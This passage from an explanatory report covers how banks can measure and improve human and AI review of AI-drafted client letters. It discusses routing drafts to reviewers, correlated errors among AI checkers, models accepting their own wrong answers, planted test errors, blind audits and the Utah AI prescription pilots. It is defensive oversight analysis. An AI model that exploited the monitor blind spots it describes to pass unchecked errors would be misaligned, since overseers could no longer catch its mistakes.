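The reviewer's improvement from 50% to 80% is plausible for two reasons. Reviewing 1,000 drafts at ninety seconds each takes 25 hours, and if she spent that time on only the 130 selected drafts, she would have eleven and a half minutes for each. Errors are also no longer rare among the drafts she reviews, and in the signal detection example with equal stakes, this raises the catch rate from 32% to 69%.

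The advantage is small, though, and modest changes reverse it:

| Assumption changed | Errors that escape with routing | Errors that escape with full review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 25 |
| Software flags 60% of wrong drafts | 26 | 25 |
| Reviewer catches 70% of flagged errors | 25.5 | 25 |
| Full review catches 60% | 22 | 20 |
| Software flags 60%, and full review catches 60% | 26 | 20 |

If the software flags 70% of the errors, the reviewer must catch more than 71% of those (0.5/0.7) for routing to do better. More false flags would make catching that share harder. If the software flagged 29% of correct drafts, as Claude did on TRIVIA+, she would receive about 310 drafts and have under five minutes for each.

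The bank could also combine the two approaches. If the reviewer spent 30 seconds on each unflagged draft and caught 20% of the errors there, a total of 19 errors would escape instead of 22. This assumes she would still catch 80% of the errors in flagged drafts with about eight minutes for each.

Some firms have a fixed amount of reviewing time, so they need to rank drafts for review. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that the riskiest drafts aren't always the best ones to review, because some errors are much easier to fix than others. They tested this on 720 answers, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, ranking by risk alone selected about 43 errors that the evidence could clearly correct, while ranking that also counted severity and ease of correction selected about 102.

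But in the test that Park and colleagues broke down by type of error, the second method left all 60 "scope distortions" unreviewed. These answers stretch a statement beyond the cases it covers, as Mrs Hale's draft does with clause 14. The main measure in the study gives no credit for stopping a wrong answer without correcting it, although that also protects a client. A bank that copied the study's ranking would send reviewers the errors that are easiest to fix and post errors like the one in Mrs Hale's draft to clients.

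### Mistakes that the checker shares

In the example, 15 wrong drafts get past the software. A second AI checker that also flagged 70% of errors would flag about ten of them if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's. If it tended to make the same mistakes, it might flag only a tenth of them, leaving 13 or 14.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from another supplier therefore helps less if both models are very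 accurate.

Confident mistakes can overlap even more. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied AI graders of essays, chatbot replies and other texts, without retrieval. On the items that a fast classifier called Jev got wrong with the most confidence, three language models gave the same wrong grade 96% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if their errors had been independent. For a second classifier, the figures were 87% and 48%.

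Passing the classifier's uncertain cases to a language model saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader. More expensive models from the same suppliers repeated the errors.

Models are worst at catching errors in their own answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models that answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers. On average, they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were.

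Hiding the answer and having the model start again didn't help much, because it produced the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. Banks that ask a model to "double-check" its drafts may get little more than the same errors again.

Results on written problems are similar. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that the more a checker's answers resembled the drafter's, the more of the drafter's errors it accepted, even when the two came from different model families. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, so checkers have more trouble spotting the errors that remain. A checker that works well now may therefore do worse when a better model writes the drafts.

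A narrower question did help in Jin and colleagues' study. They had the model identify one visible detail that would separate the proposed answer from an alternative, look for that detail without seeing either answer, and decide based on what it found. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 points lower than with the best method that only hid the answer. The bank could do something similar without a second model by having ordinary software compare the year on Mrs Hale's account record with the date of the cited terms. That check uses information the drafting model never had, so it is much less likely to repeat the model's mistake.

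### Reading some of the unflagged answers

A bank that reviews only flagged drafts can learn how many of them were wrong, but not how many errors the software missed. If the reviewer finds 28 errors, her records look the same whether 15 or 150 other wrong drafts went out unflagged.

Agreement among several checkers can't show that the unflagged answers are correct. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that when models consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to detect, so their agreement can't establish a maximum number of errors. A person has to read a sample of the unflagged answers and check them against the client's record and the current rules.

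The sample must be random. If the bank picks the unflagged drafts with the lowest confidence scores, it will again miss the errors with high scores. Random selection gives every unflagged draft the same chance of being read, whatever its score.

A small sample won't quickly show how many unflagged drafts are wrong. If 15 of 870 are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain one or two of them on average, and has about a one-in-six chance of containing none. Reading 100 more drafts would also nearly double the reviewer's load of 130. The bank could instead read 25 from each batch of 870 and add up the results. After 40 batches, it would have read 1,000 drafts and found about 17 errors on average, if the reader missed none.

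Reading some drafts from every batch also shows whether the bank's questions have changed since it set the threshold. A few errors involving 2024 accounts in the January sample would justify having a person review every draft on those accounts until the bank fixed the search.

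## How can a firm test whether its review works?

A bank can find out what its software missed by reading a sample of unflagged drafts. It needs a similar check to find out what its reviewers missed, because the figures most firms already collect can look the same whether or not reviewers catch errors.

### Two teams with the same figures

Suppose the bank has two review teams. In one month each receives 2,000 drafts, 100 of them wrong:

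| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts approved unchanged | 1,800 (90%) | 1,800 (90%) |
| Drafts edited | 200 (10%) | 200 (10%) |
| Median review time | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Complaints about wrong answers | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong answers sent | 20 | 80 |

A manager normally sees only the first four rows. Team B made as many edits as Team A, but 180 of its edits were to correct drafts. Team B spent its 90 seconds on the wording, while Team A opened the sources. If one wrong answer in fifty leads to a complaint, Team A should expect 0.4 complaints a month and Team B 1.6, so it would not be unusual for each team to get one complaint in the same month. Either kind of team could also have produced Caddy's result, in which 80% of drafts passed without revision.

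*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight, and that people may stay silent because they don't know how to object or fear that objecting will count against them.

The usual figures can still reveal an extreme case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. A median review time of five seconds per letter would be equally strong evidence. But neither team's figures in the table are that extreme, so the bank needs a test in which someone knows or works out which drafts are wrong.

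### What airports learned from planting threats

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with a kind of planted error. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener must check the bag again without the false image.

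*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these planted images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the planted images also did better in the covert tests. But the screeners caught only 79% of the real items, less than their average on the planted ones. The scores are therefore good for comparing screeners or spotting a decline, but they overstate how many real threats a screener would catch.

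Poor realism may be part of the reason. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. About a third looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

Planting errors may also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens full of letters for a rare T or O. When the researchers added screens with known targets, the students also found more of the ordinary targets (74.4% instead of 68.7% in one experiment), with hardly any false alarms. But when all the planted targets were one letter, students got no better at finding the other. Becker and colleagues also cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted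 threat image projection, compared with those that didn't.

The result suggests that a bank that plants only invented citations shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at noticing superseded terms, although checking a letter about savings is very different from looking for a T.

### Planting errors in client drafts

A bank could adapt the method like this:

1. **Choose errors that really happen.** The bank takes them from past complaints and audits, and includes omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. His first attempt was too easy, and he had to delete important text as well as insert mistakes.
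2. **Let the AI write the wrong draft.** For an old question like Mrs Hale's, the bank hides the 2024 terms from the search. The AI then produces the £49 answer in its usual style, with a working link to clause 14. A specialist outside the review team confirms that the draft is wrong and records the right answer.
3. **Add some correct drafts in the same way.** These measure false alarms, which the airport's data couldn't do. They also prevent reviewers from scoring well by rejecting anything that looks like a test.
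4. **Make sure nothing can reach a client.** The draft carries a label that reviewers can't see, and the sending software blocks anything with that label, whatever the reviewer decides. The bank also replaces the client's details with a test account that has no real address, in case the block fails.
5. **Tell the reviewer straight afterwards.** If she flags a draft that turns out not to be a test, she still has to finish checking it, because "not planted" doesn't mean "correct".

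The bank's reviewers, like the airport screeners, should know that some errors are planted, but not when. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends much the same test for people who approve an AI agent's actions, in which the planted actions are blocked before they take effect. *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option, but doesn't require it.

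The catch rate depends heavily on how hard the planted errors are to spot. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers at several levels of subtlety, and nearly every AI reviewer caught more as the errors became more blatant. If the bank's catch rate rises from 50% to 80%, it should check whether the planted errors have become easier.

Small samples also make the measured catch rate imprecise. If a team catches 12 of 20 planted errors, its observed catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If the true rate were 36%, the team would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 12 or more, and if it were 81%, the same chance of catching 12 or fewer. The interval excludes Team B's 20% but just includes Team A's 80%. If the team caught 60 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50–70%.

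Buser and colleagues found that a rough ranking of screeners required about 100 planted images per person, and that the minimum reliability recommended for decisions about someone's job required an average of 214. A bank that plants errors in 1% of 2,000 monthly drafts would need five months to collect 100 results for a whole team. It should probably use those results to judge the team and its tools rather than individual reviewers.

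### Auditing answers blind

Planted errors test only the mistakes somebody thought to plant. An audit of ordinary drafts can find others:

1. The bank picks 400 of the AI's drafts at random and keeps two versions of each, the original draft and the answer the client received.
2. It removes the reviewer's name, comments and decision.
3. An auditor reads the client's question and record, and works out the answer from the current rules.
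4. Only then does the auditor see the two versions, in random order, and mark each right or wrong.
5. A second auditor checks every reported error, and some of the versions marked right.

Suppose 20 of 400 original drafts were wrong and the reviewers corrected 12 of them. The error rate is 5%, the catch rate is 60%, and at least 2% of answers went out wrong. The test would also show any correct drafts that reviewers made wrong.

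The catch rate is again based on 12 out of 20, so its interval is as wide as before. At 20 minutes per case, the audit takes about 133 hours to estimate the catch rate no more precisely than 20 planted errors would. Its advantage is that the errors are real and occur in their natural proportions.

Hiding the first reviewer's decision can help a second reviewer catch more errors. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes a study of X-rays read by two people. The programme detected 75.5% of cancers when the second reader knew the first reader's decision and 83.1% when they didn't. False alarms also rose slightly, from 2.2% to 2.6% of women screened. This was the only direct comparison of its kind that the literature review found.

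Colleagues may also be lenient with each other. According to *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, radiologists report far fewer disagreements in routine checks of colleagues' work than in blinded studies, where the rate can reach 30% or more. One suggested reason is reluctance to criticise, but research studies also include more patients with abnormalities.

The bank has to decide what counts as an error before the audit begins. A workable rule is to count an answer as wrong if a mistake or omission in it, such as a missing waiver for bereaved customers, could change what the client pays, does or is entitled to. The rule should stay the same from one audit to the next, since a stricter auditor can halve the measured catch rate, as with the AI-written clinic notes.

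A plain random sample may contain very few of the riskiest drafts. If 10% of drafts concern old accounts, the bank could audit 50 of those and 50 of the rest, then weight each group's error rate by its share of all drafts. If the audit found ten errors in the old-account drafts (20%) and one in the rest (2%), the estimated overall error rate would be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 11%, nearly three times as high.

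A bank that sends 2,000 similar letters a month can sample them to estimate the error rate, which is what its managers need to know. An audit can't show whether any particular future letter will be right. *From Process to Evidence* objects that statistical methods don't apply to an AI-written document because it is one particular piece of writing, and that a judgement about it doesn't generalise. That is a fair point about a single unusual court filing, but not about a large set of similar letters.

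### Estimating errors from two reviewers

A cheaper method is to give the same drafts to two reviewers, who work separately, and compare the errors they find. Suppose Priya finds 12 errors and Tom finds 10, with six in common:

1. Tom found six of Priya's 12 errors, so he seems to catch about half.
2. If he catches half of all errors, his ten are half of the total, which is 20. The formula is 12 × 10 / 6.
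3. Between them they found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so both missed about four.
4. Priya's estimated catch rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and Tom's is 50%.

Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The method doesn't require an answer key, although someone should confirm that the reported errors are real. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough: five shared errors would have given a total of 24, and seven would have given 17.

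The calculation assumes that Tom is equally likely to find an error whether or not Priya finds it. Suppose another ten drafts quote the 2026 terms to customers with 2024 accounts, and neither reviewer knows that the old terms still apply. Their findings don't change, so the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30 and Priya's catch rate is 40%. Errors that are easy for both reviewers also make the estimate too low, because they increase the overlap. If Priya mostly checks fees while Tom mostly checks dates, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

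Litvak's test of AI reviewers shows that many reviewers can share a blind spot. The best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors. All the systems together caught 93, and Litvak knew about the other seven only because he had planted them. All seven were omissions, including a missing statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured.

Two specialists who took the same training course could easily share some blind spots, so a bank should treat the two-reviewer estimate as a likely minimum. It should also plant a few errors to see whether both reviewers miss the same kind.

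### When can a firm check less?

If the AI does well enough, the bank may want to stop reviewing some drafts. An audit that finds no errors is stronger evidence of the AI's accuracy when it covers more drafts.

If a share *q* of drafts is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drafts are all right is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The bank can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest rate it can't rule out is

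1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

| Drafts audited, all correct | Error rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 352 | 0.85% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A hundred clean drafts therefore rule out only error rates above 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.85%, the point at which checking stopped being worthwhile in Lijo's example, the bank needs 352 clean drafts. If one of the 352 contained an error, the bank could rule out only rates above about 1.3%. It would then need about 560 drafts in total, with no second error, to show that the rate is below 0.85%.

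Even a good system can easily fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.4%, less than half the limit, has only a 24% chance of getting through 352 drafts without an error. If a bank restarts the test after each failure until it gets a clean run, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

The audit also has to cover the AI's original drafts. If the bank audits 352 approved letters and finds no errors, it has shown that the AI and the reviewers work well together, but not that the AI would do as well alone, because the reviewers may have corrected dozens of those letters.

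The result also depends on the auditor's own catch rate. If she catches only 60% of wrong drafts, finding no errors in 352 drafts rules out only error rates above about 1.4% (0.85% / 0.6).

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah relaxes human review in stages. In October 2026 the state approved an AI from Nolla Health that can write first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

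| Patients | What a physician does | What a clean record would show by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approves every prescription | Error rate below about 3% |
| 101–500 | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards | Error rate below about 0.6% |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column applies the 3/*n* rule, counting one decision per patient. It assumes that the physician notices every error, but she isn't a blind auditor, because she sees the AI's decision when she checks it. If she catches half the errors, 100 approvals without a correction rule out only error rates above about 6%.

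If 1% of the AI's decisions are wrong, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 contain no errors. On average, four of the next 400 patients would then receive a wrong decision before the physician reviewed it. That may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, but a bank shouldn't use the same numbers for letters about powers of attorney. The bank should also decide in advance how many errors would stop it from moving to the next stage.

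Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, reviews more cases. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from a US law firm, says the initial review covers 250 renewals for each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%.

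If 250 clean renewals were spread evenly over ten classes, each class would have 25, enough to rule out only error rates above about 11%. A bank has the same problem if it treats clean letters about lost cards as evidence that its letters about old savings accounts are accurate.

### What restarts the count

A clean record applies to the system that produced it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* would normally void earlier test results after a change to the model or the software around it, the removal of an important control, or a move into a new area of work. For a bank, that might mean:

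| What changed | What the bank should test again |
|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or the search settings | Every kind of draft |
| Documents added, replaced or withdrawn | Drafts on the subjects they cover |
| A new product or group of clients | Drafts for that product or group |
| The reviewers, their screen or their time limit | The catch rate, with new planted errors |

The arrival of the 2026 terms belongs in the second row. A clean record on savings drafts, like the software's error guarantee, would have stopped being valid that January, but a clean record on letters about lost cards could have remained valid.

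After changing models, the bank should measure the reviewers' catch rate again, since the new model may make different kinds of errors.

The bank might not know that its model has changed. Litvak notes that several of the model names he used were aliases, which let the supplier update the model without changing its name. A bank should ask for a fixed version, or at least notice of each change.

Utah's contract with Nolla for a 12-month pilot gives some protection against unannounced changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written approval signed by all parties for any amendment to the agreed methods and safety protocol. A bank could similarly require whoever runs its audits to sign off on changes to the model or the document collection.

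*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also suggests letting a test result expire after a set number of days unless new evidence renews it. The bank would then have to test again even if nobody had noticed a change.
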